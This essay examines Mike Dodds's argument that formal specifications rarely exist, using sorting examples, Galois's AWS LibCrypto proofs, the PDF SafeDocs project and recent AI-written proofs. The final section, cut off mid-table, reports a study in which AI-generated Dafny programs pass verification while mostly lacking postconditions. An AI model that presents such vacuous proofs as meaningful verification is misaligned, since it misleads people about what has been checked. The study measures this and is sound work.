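# Mike Dodds's essay "Specifications Don't Exist" and the problem of knowing what to verify

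## What the essay argues

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system does what it should. A test checks a program's result on one input, while a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that people have verified this way. He adds that few industrial engineers use the method, even for medical devices and aircraft.

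Galois, a research company in Portland, Oregon, divides system engineering into three tasks in *Generative AI for Specifications*: specification (what a system should do), implementation (what it does), and verification (whether the two agree). Someone or something has to supply the specification, and a proof needs a formal one, written in mathematics or logic precisely enough to prove things against.

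*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Mike Dodds published on Galois's blog in mid-2025, argues that people rarely have formal specifications for their systems. Dodds thinks that only a few kinds of system, such as compilers and cryptographic libraries, are suited to formal specification. If he is right, the lack of specifications will limit how widely verification can be used, even if proofs become easier to produce.

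Dodds was an academic in Britain until 2017 and then joined Galois, which Dodds (2024) describes in *Proofs in the Wild* as a contract research shop of 110 people, working largely for the US defence department. Much of his evidence comes from planning projects with clients there. The essay and a companion article on selling formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems) grew out of a talk he gave in late 2024. He does not say which talk, but Galois's *2024: Year in Review* lists two that fit, *Proofs in the Wild* and *N Things I Learned Trying to Do Formal Methods in Industry*. The slides of *Proofs in the Wild* already contain the core of the essay.

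### A specification for sorting

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. Write x for the list that goes in and y for the list that comes out, with items y₁ to yₘ. The obvious demand is that the output be in order:

(1) yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this demand. An empty list has no neighbouring items, so no two neighbours can be in the wrong order. To rule that program out, one has to add that the output contains exactly the input's items, each as many times as before:

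(2) count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every value v,

where count(v, y) is the number of times v occurs in y. Here is how some possible outputs fare when the input is [3,1,2]:

| Output | (1) In order? | (2) Same items? |
|---|---|---|
| [] | yes, there are no pairs to compare | no, 3 occurs once in x and never in y |
| [3,1,2] | no, 3 > 1 | yes |
| [1,2,2,3] | yes | no, 2 occurs twice in y |
| [1,2,3] | yes | yes |

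The numbers 3, 1 and 2 have six arrangements, and only [1,2,3] satisfies both conditions. So for plain numbers, (1) and (2) together determine the output.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that insertion sort meets (1) and (2). Insertion sort starts with an empty result list. It takes the input's items one at a time and puts each in front of the first larger item in the result, or at the end if there is none. The empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps an ordered list in order and adds only that one item. So when the input runs out, (1) and (2) both hold, however long the input was. In a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, one writes this argument as a script, and a program called the proof checker rejects it if any step does not follow.

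Dodds's slides describe this arrangement as a guess followed by a check. Finding the proof takes a lot of work, but nobody needs to trust the person or tool that found it, because checking it takes little work and gives the same result every time. People do have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, which is a formal description of the hardware, users and physics around the system. The empty-list program gets through because of a gap in this trusted base. If the specification contains only condition (1), the checker will accept a valid proof that the useless program is correct.

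Even (1) and (2) leave something open once the list holds records and not bare numbers. Let the input be (Ng, 30), (Abel, 25), (Cruz, 30), and sort by age, so that (1) now compares ages. Abel comes first. After that, Ng may come before Cruz or Cruz before Ng, and both outputs meet both conditions. A further condition would decide the matter:

(3) for every key k, the records with key k stand in the same order in y as in x.

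Programmers call a sort that meets (3) "stable". Someone needs (3) if they sort a staff list by surname and then by department, and expect the surnames to stay in order within each department. Someone who only wants the median age does not need it, and may prefer a faster program that violates it. No theorem can settle whether (3) belongs in the specification. The people who use the function have to decide, and quite possibly they have never thought about it.

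### From the aliens to the forecast

Dodds opens his essay with two stories. In one, aliens will destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified version of GCC within a year. GCC is a widely used compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The heads of the G7 hand an enormous cheque to Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Warehouses of mathematicians write Rocq proofs day and night and finish in time. Dodds bets that the project would cost less than a run of Marvel films, which he puts at $2.2–2.4 billion. His point is that people know how to verify a compiler, and nobody has verified GCC because the benefit would not justify the expense.

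In the other story, the aliens want a verified web browser, and Leroy has to ask them for a formal definition of a web browser, which nobody has. More mathematicians would not help, because they would have no theorem to prove. Here Dodds makes his strongest claim, that outside a few domains there is reason to believe "no precise and coherent specification can be written".

The contrast between compilers and browsers is a little too clean. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) point out that two parts of GCC rest on incompatible ideas of what a pointer is. One part treats a pointer as tied to the block of memory it came from, and the other treats it as a plain number. Each idea permits different optimisations. Anyone verifying GCC would have to pick one, and so decide what C programs ought to mean. The need for such decisions is supposed to be what makes browsers harder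 to verify than compilers. The first story probably still holds, because Leroy could make the choice and carry on, but the difference is one of degree, with a compiler presumably needing far fewer such choices than a browser.

Dodds then asks why anyone wants a formal specification. His answer is that people can examine it instead of the system, as they would a map. It need not cover everything. The borrow checker of the programming language Rust guarantees only that a program will not generate memory errors, and that is already useful. From experience he lists five traits that the most useful formal specifications tend to have, and the sorting function shows what each amounts to:

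- Mathematically clean: fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write it. Sorting needs an order and a way to count.
- Easy to reason about: people or tools can use it to understand the system. Conditions (1) and (2) are easier to grasp than the code of a fast sorting program.
- Encapsulated: the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there. For sorting, a list goes in and a list comes out.
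- Broadly agreed upon: designers and users accept that the system should match it. Ties are where sorting could fall short.
- Stable under change: when the system evolves, the specification changes little. One can swap insertion sort for a faster method and keep both conditions as they are.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels (minimal operating system cores) have these traits, and Dodds calls such systems naturally formalizable. He remarks that they are also exactly the success stories of formal verification. Verification may have succeeded there because those systems are easy to specify, but they may also look easy now because researchers spent decades inventing notations for them. Dodds grants much of this second explanation in a footnote, where he says that these systems are naturally specifiable only with today's tools, which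 took half a century to develop. If so, more kinds of systems could become naturally formalizable as the tools improve.

Dodds then offers the hypothesis that once a good formal specification exists, verifying the system is "not difficult, merely expensive". The compiler CompCert and the microkernel seL4 support this, since both have proofs. But their makers designed them with proof in mind, whereas GCC is millions of lines of code that nobody wrote for that purpose. Enough money may well make it possible to verify a system like GCC too, but no one has spent enough to find out.

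Most systems do not get this far because, Dodds argues, they have too many specifications. Developers write design documents, manuals, slide decks, user stories, tests and code comments. For an old system, the code itself may be the specification, so any change is by definition a violation. Each of these covers part of the behaviour, and they do not match. When Dodds asks a client for the specification of a giant system, he may get two slides or 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose. When verification then finds behaviour that contradicts the document, he hears that it doesn't matter or that the team changed that six months ago.

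Writing a better specification with the client is no faster. Dodds asks whether the specification should allow a certain behaviour, and the client has never considered the situation. He explains that allowing it means permitting another behaviour as well. The client doesn't know about that one either, and asks how long this will take. These questions are like the one about ties in a sorted list, but a large system raises many of them, and one answer constrains the next.

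Dodds does not blame the clients. Writing a formal specification requires a high-level view of the whole system, which engineers typically do not have and, he thinks, do not need to build it. People write informal specifications to communicate with each other, and a document can do that even if parts of it are wrong. Systems also grow piece by piece. Dodds describes a core that obeys some formal specification, surrounded by areas where it is unclear what the system should do or whether its designer should care. His main example is the PDF format, which Galois spent several years trying to formalize.

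So far, the effort of proof has dominated formal verification, and specification has been a secondary concern. AI may soon make proofs easy to produce and abundant. If so, Dodds expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck because, as he writes, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model). In Bluesky posts from December 2024, he was already optimistic that proofs would become much easier to produce, and he thought specification was the much harder problem. Some later evidence is consistent with this view. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of AI agents on real software issues, the bottleneck was writing a correct specification.

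The essay's brief line about Claude covers two different jobs. The first is turning a 7,000-page document into logic and listing the places where it contradicts itself. A machine could do this, and in his own slides Dodds lists people and AI writing specifications together as a plausible idea. The second is deciding between the contradictory passages. An AI system could propose that tied items keep their original order, and it might usually guess right, but the proposal becomes a specification only when the people concerned accept it. The forecast is safest as a claim about this second job. How stuck people will be depends on how much of the present difficulty comes from the first.

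Dodds ends with some hope. A test case is a partial specification that developers write willingly, because it is immediately useful and takes little effort. The newsletter *Computer Things* gives the example of requiring a function Max to return 3 on the list [1,3,2], which a programmer can check with a yes or no. This specification is very partial, since a program that returned 3 for every list would pass. Dodds wants specification tools with the same advantages, and he compares specifying to programming, since both are ways of expressing what one wants. Programming is also very hard, but carefully designed languages and tools have made it accessible to hundreds of millions of people. People will still have to work out what they want, but tools might make that work much more common.

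### Three claims under one title

"Specifications don't exist" can mean that nobody has written them, that people disagree about what they should contain, or that nobody could write them. Dodds shifts between these claims, though they call for different remedies and some are much better supported than others.

Most systems clearly have no written formal specification. The client stories illustrate this, as does the small size of the profession. Dodds guesses, with low confidence, that the United States has fewer than 1,000 proof-focused engineers in industry. If the lack of written specifications were the only problem, more labour would solve it, and a browser would be in the same position as GCC.

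Dodds's evidence of disagreement is good, if anecdotal. The documents conflict, and the clients do not treat any one of them as binding. *It Takes a Village* (2025) reports the same problem in network protocols, noting that building a formal model commonly reveals gaps and inconsistencies, and that a formal specification can expose disagreement over what the protocol "is". But the clients in Dodds's dialogues often have no view at all. An undecided question is easier to resolve than a contested one because someone with authority can answer it, as a programming language's designers do when they declare that its sort function is stable.

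The claim that no specification can be written is the least supported in the essay. Dodds does not prove it or claim to, and his wording varies from "can be written" near the beginning to "seems impossible today" when he discusses PDF. Taken literally, the claim is false, because one can always write some formal specification, such as that the program never crashes. Given a mathematical definition of the programming language, even the program's own code can serve as an exact specification, but the program then meets it trivially, bugs included, and nobody learns anything from the proof. The claim must therefore be that for many systems no formal specification is at once precise, broad enough to cover what users care about, simple enough to be worth reading and acceptable to the people concerned. That is plausible for a browser, but it is a claim about people and usefulness more than about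 what mathematics can express, and new notations or a powerful standards body could make such a specification possible.

The essay also leaves plenty of room for verifying parts of systems. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha observes that engineers can often formalize lower-level specifications even when they can't formalize the highest-level goals, such as attractiveness. His example is a University of Washington project on the software that controls a neutron therapy machine. A browser contains parsers and cryptographic code, both of which Dodds lists as naturally formalizable. The second party of aliens could have proofs about those parts, and perhaps a proof that the whole program is free of memory errors, but they could not have a proof that the program is a browser.

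### Why not begin with the specification?

In a footnote, Dodds responds to the objection that engineers could write a coherent specification first and build to it, instead of letting systems grow without one. His one-sentence answer is that he doubts this would pass the cost/benefit test in most cases. The companion article, *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, gives the reasoning, which is that each client has a break-even line and most formal methods projects fall below it.

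This is a convincing description of how firms behave, but it is odd support for the essay's title, because it implies that the engineers could have written a specification had it been worth their while. Whether it is worth their while can change. Dodds himself expects AI to make proof cheaper, which would raise the return on having a specification to prove things against. Going without a specification also has costs. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe how the lack of precise specifications for C, PDF and other shared foundations let incompatible assumptions build up that are now expensive or even infeasible to repair. Those costs fall mostly on users and on society, so a vendor's cost/benefit test leaves them out.

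Even so, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want developers to write partial specifications alongside the code, as tests that a computer can run. They do not argue for writing formal specifications up front as a rule. For sorting, such a test would be a small program that checks whether an input and output satisfy (1) and (2). Developers can run it on a million random lists the day they write it, without proving anything. When it reports a failure, either the code or the specification is wrong, and somebody has to work out which. Proof can come later if anyone wants more assurance. This approach comes close to what Dodds asks for at the end of his essay, and it makes the objection's choice between a complete specification at the start and none at all less stark. The undecided questions still need answers, but they come up one at a time, each with a concrete case.

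### Responses to the essay

Few direct responses to the essay are on record. Dodds announced it on Bluesky in July 2025. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod discuss many of the same issues a year later but do not cite it. The companion article drew far more discussion, including a 76-comment Hacker News thread opened by azhenley, but those comments are about the market for formal methods, not this essay.

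The few forum comments on the essay itself accept its main distinction and look for cases that fall in between. Their example is a banking app whose makers might well want a guarantee that a payment goes out only after the customer has confirmed it. Because the makers control the whole app, they have the authority to define "confirmed". It isn't especially hard to describe the interface as a set of states with permitted moves between them, but it is hard to connect that description to real screens when every redesign moves the buttons. Researchers tend to verify the back end instead, where the boundaries are stable. Such an app could have agreement, one of Dodds's five traits, but lack another, stability under change.

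## Two industrial cases, a cryptographic library and the PDF format

Galois has worked on both kinds of system that Dodds describes. Its engineers verified parts of a cryptographic library for Amazon Web Services (AWS), taking the specification from published algorithms. They also tried to write a specification of the PDF format for DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

### What Galois proved about AWS LibCrypto

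Amazon's AWS LibCrypto descends from OpenSSL through Google's BoringSSL and shares much of its code with both. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a 2021 paper by Boston, Breese and colleagues, reports proofs about two of the library's algorithms. AES-256-GCM encrypts data and lets the receiver detect tampering, and SHA-384 computes a short fingerprint of a file or message.

Both algorithms have fixed public definitions. The team wrote these in 435 lines of Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, largely by reusing versions from earlier projects. Another 168 lines describe the eight functions that other programs call, including how each one lays out its data in memory. A Cryptol specification also runs as a program, so the library is correct if it and the specification return the same result for the same input.

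The library's code looks very different from its specification, because programmers have spent years making it fast. One step of SHA-384 scrambles a 64-bit word x. Write Rₙ(x) for x with its bits rotated n places to the right, and ⊕ for the operation that compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The specification of this step is

Σ(x) = R₂₈(x) ⊕ R₃₄(x) ⊕ R₃₉(x).

The library computes this instead:

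R₂₈(x ⊕ R₆(x ⊕ R₅(x))).

The two are equal because rotating a combination of words gives the same result as combining the rotated words, and successive rotations add up. So the innermost x is rotated by 5 + 6 + 28 = 39 places, the middle one by 6 + 28 = 34, and the outer one by 28.

Galois's tool, the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), runs the compiled code on symbols instead of numbers, which produces a formula for each output in terms of the inputs. If this step succeeds, the code has no memory errors on the inputs covered. SAW then passes the code's formula and the specification's to an automatic solver, which checks whether they agree. The solver could confirm the identity above when the engineers posed it separately, but it did not find it inside the full algorithm, so they had to supply it as one of the 30 rules in the SHA-384 proof.

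The project took about nine person-months, which somewhat supports Dodds's hypothesis that verification is merely expensive once a good specification exists. In one respect it is better evidence than CompCert or seL4, because nobody wrote this code with proof in mind. However, the project covered only two algorithms, which are far smaller than GCC.

AWS has continued the work. AWS (2024) reports that the proofs covered several more algorithms and ran to roughly 10,000 lines of SAW script. Slides from AWS (2026) describe newer code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The C code has 384 proofs of memory and type safety, and the assembly code has 63 proofs that also cover correctness and constant running time. Constant running time, which the 2021 proofs did not address, matters because attackers can sometimes infer a key from how long a computation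 takes.

### What the buyer has to understand

The 2021 proofs held only for certain lengths of input. With a fixed length, every loop runs a fixed number of times, and SAW can write out all the steps. The engineers chose lengths that exercised every branch of the code and inspected the loops by hand for the rest. Later they proved a version for any size. In the companion article on Galois's blog, Dodds recalls that the two theorems seemed extremely similar and that the second took nearly as much work all over again. (He says the first version fixed the key sizes, but in the 2021 paper it is the length of the data that is fixed.)

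Dodds attributes the extra work to "technical reasons", and the loops are probably the cause. One can check insertion sort on every list of three items by writing out what happens, but lists of any length need a general argument, even though a client would see only a few words' difference between these results in a contract.

Galois and AWS handled such limits by writing them down. Dodds remembers a page with 30 or 40 caveats. A version of the page in AWS's proof repository fits that description, with 25 named caveats and a further 18 functions that need special treatment from the compiler. Here are five of the caveats:

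| Caveat | What it means |
|---|---|
| MemCorrect | The proofs assume that the functions for reserving and freeing memory work. |
| NoEngine | Where a function accepts a plug-in "engine", the proofs cover only the case without one. |
| NoInline | The proofs assume that the compiler keeps certain functions separate. |
| GcmMultipleOf16 | The proofs cover AES-GCM updates only for data in whole blocks of 16 bytes. |
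| GcmADNotVerified | The proofs do not cover AES-GCM with additional data, which the sender authenticates but does not encrypt. |

The last of these is clearly worded, but a buyer can't tell whether it is a technicality or a gap in the proof without knowing that TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, supplies additional data with every record it encrypts using AES-GCM. Removing a caveat can also introduce others. The newer AES-GCM proof no longer has the limit on input lengths, but it has five caveats of its own. One is that the specification now describes an optimized form of the algorithm, so somebody still has to check that this form matches the published one. In a later version of the page, AWS added a 26th caveat and removed the elliptic-curve algorithms from the displayed table, without stating why.

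Dodds (2022), in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, calls external specifications the riskiest parts of a proof. If a specification assumes that an input is positive and another program passes in a negative number, the theorem is still true, but it guarantees nothing about what happens next. Boston and colleagues also thought accidental errors were most likely to be in the specifications, so people from both Galois and AWS reviewed every line.

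Caveats also get lost inside the client's company. Dodds describes a typical sequence in which Galois delivers technical results with technical caveats, and the client's engineers simplify both. The chief technology officer then repeats only the results, and the publicity team announces that Galois has shown there are no bugs. Each person gives a reasonable explanation to someone less technical, without meaning to deceive, but a few months later a bug turns up and the client is furious. Dodds himself simplifies a little later in the same article when he writes that the LibCrypto project gave "bulletproof confidence that the library was correct", although AWS has proofs for only some of the library's algorithms.

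He also admits that he has not read the formal model behind seL4's proof in detail, and guesses that most seL4 users haven't either. They rely on the phrase "formally verified". If he is right, few of them examine the specification instead of the system.

### SafeDocs and the attempt to define PDF

Adobe released PDF in 1993, and it later became an international standard. ISO's *Document management* (2020) defines the current version in 986 pages but gives no method for checking whether a file or a reader conforms. According to DARPA (2023), the standard also depends on more than 70 other documents. Attackers have used this complexity to hide malicious content from scanners and to make digitally signed files look intact after tampering.

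DARPA started its Safe Documents programme, SafeDocs, in 2018. DARPA's *SafeDocs* page sets out a plan in three steps:

1. Work out the syntax that files really use, including violations of the standard that readers deliberately accept.
2. Find a simpler subset that keeps the format's essential functions.
3. Build tools for making verified parsers for that subset, and translators that convert existing files into it.

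Galois contributed two tools. The Format Analysis Workbench runs many existing readers over a large collection of files and groups the files by what the readers output. Once engineers understand a format, they describe it in DaeDaLus, a language Galois built for the purpose. As Galois' *Getting Started* guide explains, values that a parser has already read can affect how it reads the rest. For example, a description can tell the parser to read a number n and then n items. A compiler turns the description into a parser in C++ or Haskell.

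Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes a gap that this work found in the PDF standard. A PDF can contain small "inline" images, whose properties may have full names or abbreviations, such as Width or W. Suppose a file gives Width as 200 and then W as 100. A PDF viewer could use the full name (200), the abbreviation (100), the earlier value (200) or the later one (100), or it could reject the file. The standard had lacked a rule for this since 1993. Galois made a test file with eight such images, and six prominent viewers displayed it in different ways.

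An engineer found the gap while trying to simplify the DaeDaLus description, where the full name and the abbreviation seemed to need the same treatment. As with tied records in a sorted list, somebody had to decide what should happen. The PDF Association, the industry body that coordinates the standard, discussed the options and decided that the abbreviation takes precedence.

Other disagreements come from files that plainly break the rules. When a file doesn't open, people tend to blame the PDF reader rather than the program that made the file, so every reader tries to repair broken files. Each development team has to guess what a broken file was supposed to contain, and the guesses differ. The makers of faulty PDFs have little reason to improve them, because the files open anyway. Wyatt, the PDF Association's chief technology officer, adds that developers copy other programs or files they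 find in circulation, which produces even more malformed files.

Dodds says in his essay on Galois's blog that in a large collection of PDFs, some files conform tightly to the standard, and others are malformed in ways designed to trigger a vulnerability. The researchers could not say whether most of the files were good or bad, and they called their diagram of this the "potato of doom". Dodds gives no counts, and the size of the uncertain group depends on the test one applies. Wyatt regards the standard as the "law" that defines a valid PDF, and on that view a file that breaks a rule is invalid. But many such files are still useful to the people who open them, and the standard did not address the inline images.

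Other accounts of the same project are more positive. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024), in *Daedalus*, report that they described 20 formats in the language and built a reference implementation of PDF with the PDF Association. When testers attacked several PDF parsers in an exercise, theirs was the only one without a defect. DARPA reports that the programme's teams filed 117 clarifications to the PDF standard, of which ISO had approved 88 by June 2023. The project also produced the PDF Association's *Arlington PDF Model*, a machine-readable description of all the objects the standard defines, though developers still need the standard itself. Staff at the PDF Association (2023) predicted that the project would change their industry profoundly, but that this would take years. DARPA had awarded the association $1.3 million for the final phase, so its staff are not neutral judges.

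### Which grammar is the right one?

Dodds lists parsers among naturally formalizable systems, but PDF is his main example of a system that is not. The abstract of a talk, *Parsing and Understanding in a Messy World* (2024), resolves this apparent contradiction by separating two problems. It is often unclear how people should understand the data, and even when that is clear, a correct parser is hard to build.

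To see the difference, let L be the set of files that count as PDFs, and let m(s) be the content of a file s in L. A parser P is correct if

P(s) = m(s) for every s in L, and P rejects every s outside L.

Given L and m, a parser is an ordinary target for verification, but people have not agreed on L and m for PDF. Proving a parser correct for one choice of L and m does not show that the choice was right.

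Dodds concludes that the finished PDF specification was neither descriptive nor normative, meaning that it did not capture what real PDF readers do or what the researchers thought they should do. As long as existing readers differ, no choice of m can describe them all. If one shows an image 200 pixels wide and another shows it 100 pixels wide, m(s) would need two values. The specification could permit both values, but then two correct readers could show the same contract or invoice differently, which users don't want.

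A normative specification doesn't face this obstacle. Somebody could choose a rule for each doubtful case, as the PDF Association did for inline images, and the 88 approved clarifications also suggest that agreement is possible. Browser makers did something similar with the HTML5 standard, which gives an exact procedure for turning any string of characters, however badly formed, into the structure of a web page. That took years, but it shows that a specification can include rules for repairing broken input.

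PDF may be a harder case, because it has around 60 viewers and decades of stored files. Vendors have reasons to agree on basic features, since people expect a shared document to look the same everywhere. They have much less reason to stop repairing malformed files, because a vendor that became strict while the others stayed lenient would lose users. The PDF case is therefore good evidence that agreement is slow and that vendors gain little from it, but weak evidence that a specification is impossible. That fits the milder of Dodds's two wordings, "seems impossible today".

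SafeDocs' plan for a strict subset avoids much of the problem. A military network could convert every incoming PDF into the subset and discard whatever it can't convert. The converter still has to choose an interpretation of each doubtful file, but everyone on the network then sees the same document. Endignoux, Levillain and Migeon (2016) had earlier proposed a restricted syntax in *Caradoc*, after testing PDF readers on hand-made files. An organization that can refuse files could adopt such a subset now, but a company selling a PDF reader to the public probably couldn't, because its customers will want to open everything they receive.

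Memory safety needs even less agreement. A parser generated from a DaeDaLus description is meant to be free of memory errors whether or not anyone accepts the description as the true definition of PDF. In the AWS project, Galois also proved memory safety before taking on correctness. Memory safety removes a large class of attacks, but it doesn't prevent a forged signature from looking valid, because a PDF reader can misinterpret a file without any memory error.

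### What clients pay for

DARPA paid for SafeDocs, as one would expect from the companion article, *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*. In a typical proof project, Dodds explains, engineers write definitions, prove supporting results and finally prove the main theorem, so the client gets little benefit until the end. When clients ask what a small budget would buy, the answer may be "some definitions". Dodds then suggests four times as much time and eight times as much money, and most clients don't call back. The first few tests, by contrast, may find a bug the same day.

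Many clients also don't want to pay for more correctness, because they have already budgeted for bugs or designed their systems to survive them. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no benefit in a better method, because reliability did not affect its sales. The company did care a great deal about compliance testing, because the product could not go on sale without it, and its engineers wrote huge numbers of compliance tests by hand. Dodds calls AWS LibCrypto a case of "gold plating", where proof comes after years of audits and testing. He says few organizations have components that justify this.

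In the Hacker News discussion of the Galois article, the most direct objection was that cost is not the main obstacle. One commenter argued that people buy expensive things they want, but that a proof is worth having only if you agree with the abstract model behind it. Another added that most software has no such model. Deployment software, for instance, may be little more than a hundred business rules for a hundred things that can go wrong. *Specifications Don't Exist*, the companion to the Galois article, makes the same argument. Dodds would probably agree with the objection, and the two articles are easier to defend together than separately, since the lack of an agreed model is one reason why proof projects cost so much and deliver so late.

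A third commenter answered the deployment example with a deployment process they had modelled in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps. The model left out some special cases but still established the safety property they needed. Commenters disagreed about how many programmers could do this. Some thought interns could learn it, while one with almost 40 years in the field knew of very few people who really understand their own programs.

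An aerospace engineer described working from a Word document of more than 100 pages that contained contradictions. A formal specification would have exposed them but been very expensive, and the regulator expected tests of the whole system, not a proof. Better tools alone would not be enough here, because the company would still have to pay for the tests.

In the longest comment, a reader defended the ordinary practice of fixing the bugs that people actually hit. A program may have an astronomical number of faulty states and still run for years, because normal use reaches only a tiny, mostly correct fraction of all its states. That seems right for much office software, but the argument holds only if nobody is looking for the faulty states. People who create malicious PDFs or attack cryptographic code search for them deliberately.

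## Software whose proofs are written by AI

In June 2025, when proofs were still hard to produce, Dodds forecast that once they became easy, a lack of specifications would hold people back. By late 2026 AI systems had written machine-checked proofs about more than a hundred open-source libraries, so one can now look at what people chose to prove and where they got the specifications.

### Dodds's experiment with Claude Code

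In September 2025, Dodds ran an early test himself, asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to formalize in Lean a paper he had co-written in 2009. The paper sets out a logic for checking that each thread of a program does only what it has permission to do. He described the result in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. The agent wrote a plan, and Dodds told it to work through the stages but wrote almost no Lean himself. The agent stated each theorem with a placeholder for the proof, which it filled in later. About halfway through the plan, he had 2,535 lines of Lean, about 1,232 of them proof.

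Dodds thinks the work probably took longer than it would have by hand. When the agent got a proof step wrong, Lean rejected it and the agent could try again. He blames the lost time on conceptual errors, which were rare but produced no error message. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into code comments and later relied on them, so Dodds had to untangle many changes at once.

By Dodds's line counts, proofs make up about half the code, and most of the rest is definitions and theorem statements. He also writes that definitions make up more than 60% of the code, which doesn't fit those counts. Lean cannot check whether the definition of a "permission" matches the one in the 2009 paper. Dodds found the definitions plausible, but he says he could be certain only after an arduous audit. This was a favourable case, since the source was a mathematical paper that already contained precise definitions,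 and one of its authors was supervising.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

AI now writes proofs faster than in that experiment. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced a collaboration with the startup Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks and covers 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them, which would be impossible at this length.

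Anthropic took the statements to prove from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Whoever sets one up writes a short piece of code, the entry point, that takes a string of bytes b and passes it to the library. Write R(b) for the outcome. If the fuzzer tries n inputs and finds nothing, the developers know that

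R(bᵢ) = normal exit for i = 1, …, n.

The theorem replaces the sample with every input up to a certain size:

R(b) = normal exit for every b shorter than 64 MB.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a check a programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so they can't all be tested. A proof can cover them all with a general argument, as the proof about insertion sort did for lists of every length.

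Any proof about R requires a world model. Here the model consists of a RISC-V processor and a simplified Linux, running a self-contained program with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) and malfunctioning hardware among the remaining risks.

Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V. Compiling the same library for an x86 laptop produces different machine code, which the theorem does not cover. This limit may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program. Leip believes it is the first such proof published.

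The specification came from fuzz tests that people had written to find bugs. Anthropic did not have to ask what a library was for, because hardly anyone wants a library to crash. But such a specification leaves out a lot. Suppose a fuzz test for the sorting function turns the input bytes into a list, sorts it and discards the result. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the resulting theorem, unless the test also asserts condition (2).

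These modest theorems were still worth proving. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This counts somewhat against the forecast that people would get stuck. Dodds ended his essay by praising test cases as specifications that developers write willingly, and OSS-Fuzz already had a large stock of them that no one had yet proved. For some targets, Anthropic published specifications that it could not prove, so the obstacle there was still the proof.

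The forecast does better on properties beyond not crashing. A proof that libexpat doesn't crash gives no assurance that it reads XML correctly, and a fuzz test gives that assurance only if its author wrote down what "correctly" means.

An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. OpenNET describes an interpreter for part of Python. Claude wrote the interpreter and a proof that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. To test this, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Dodds would recognize CPython as a system whose code is its specification, bugs included, which is fine if people want a faithful copy.

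### Cryptography and its trusted base

Dodds also predicted that naturally formalizable systems would be verified first, and cryptography supports this prediction. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental library written entirely by language models, with Lean proofs that its code matches a specification of each algorithm and runs in constant time. It supports six processor families and every algorithm that a popular Python cryptography package uses. Five years earlier, Galois had needed nine person-months to verify two algorithms.

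*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. Lean accepted a proof only if it established the approved specification. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor.

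That is a good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still about 40 times the length of the specification that Galois and AWS reviewed line by line. The properties were already familiar. For instance, cryptographers had long before defined forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today cannot read yesterday's messages.

Trusted code can fail even when the theorem is right. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The verified application code had no memory errors after 105 million runs, according to the passage quoted on jmason.ie, and both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. That seems a strong result for the proofs, though attackers can also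 exploit bugs in code the proofs don't cover.

### Proofs of very little

In these projects, someone deliberately chose a property to prove. AI can skip that step when it writes the program, the specification and the proof together. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer states what a function guarantees in an "ensures" clause, or postcondition, and the verifier tries to prove it. Without a postcondition, the verifier still checks things like whether the program terminates, and reports success if those checks pass.

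They rebuilt an earlier team's system for generating verified Python programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming exercises. They then counted how many of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had one that mentioned a function or condition defined in the separate specification file:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
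|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
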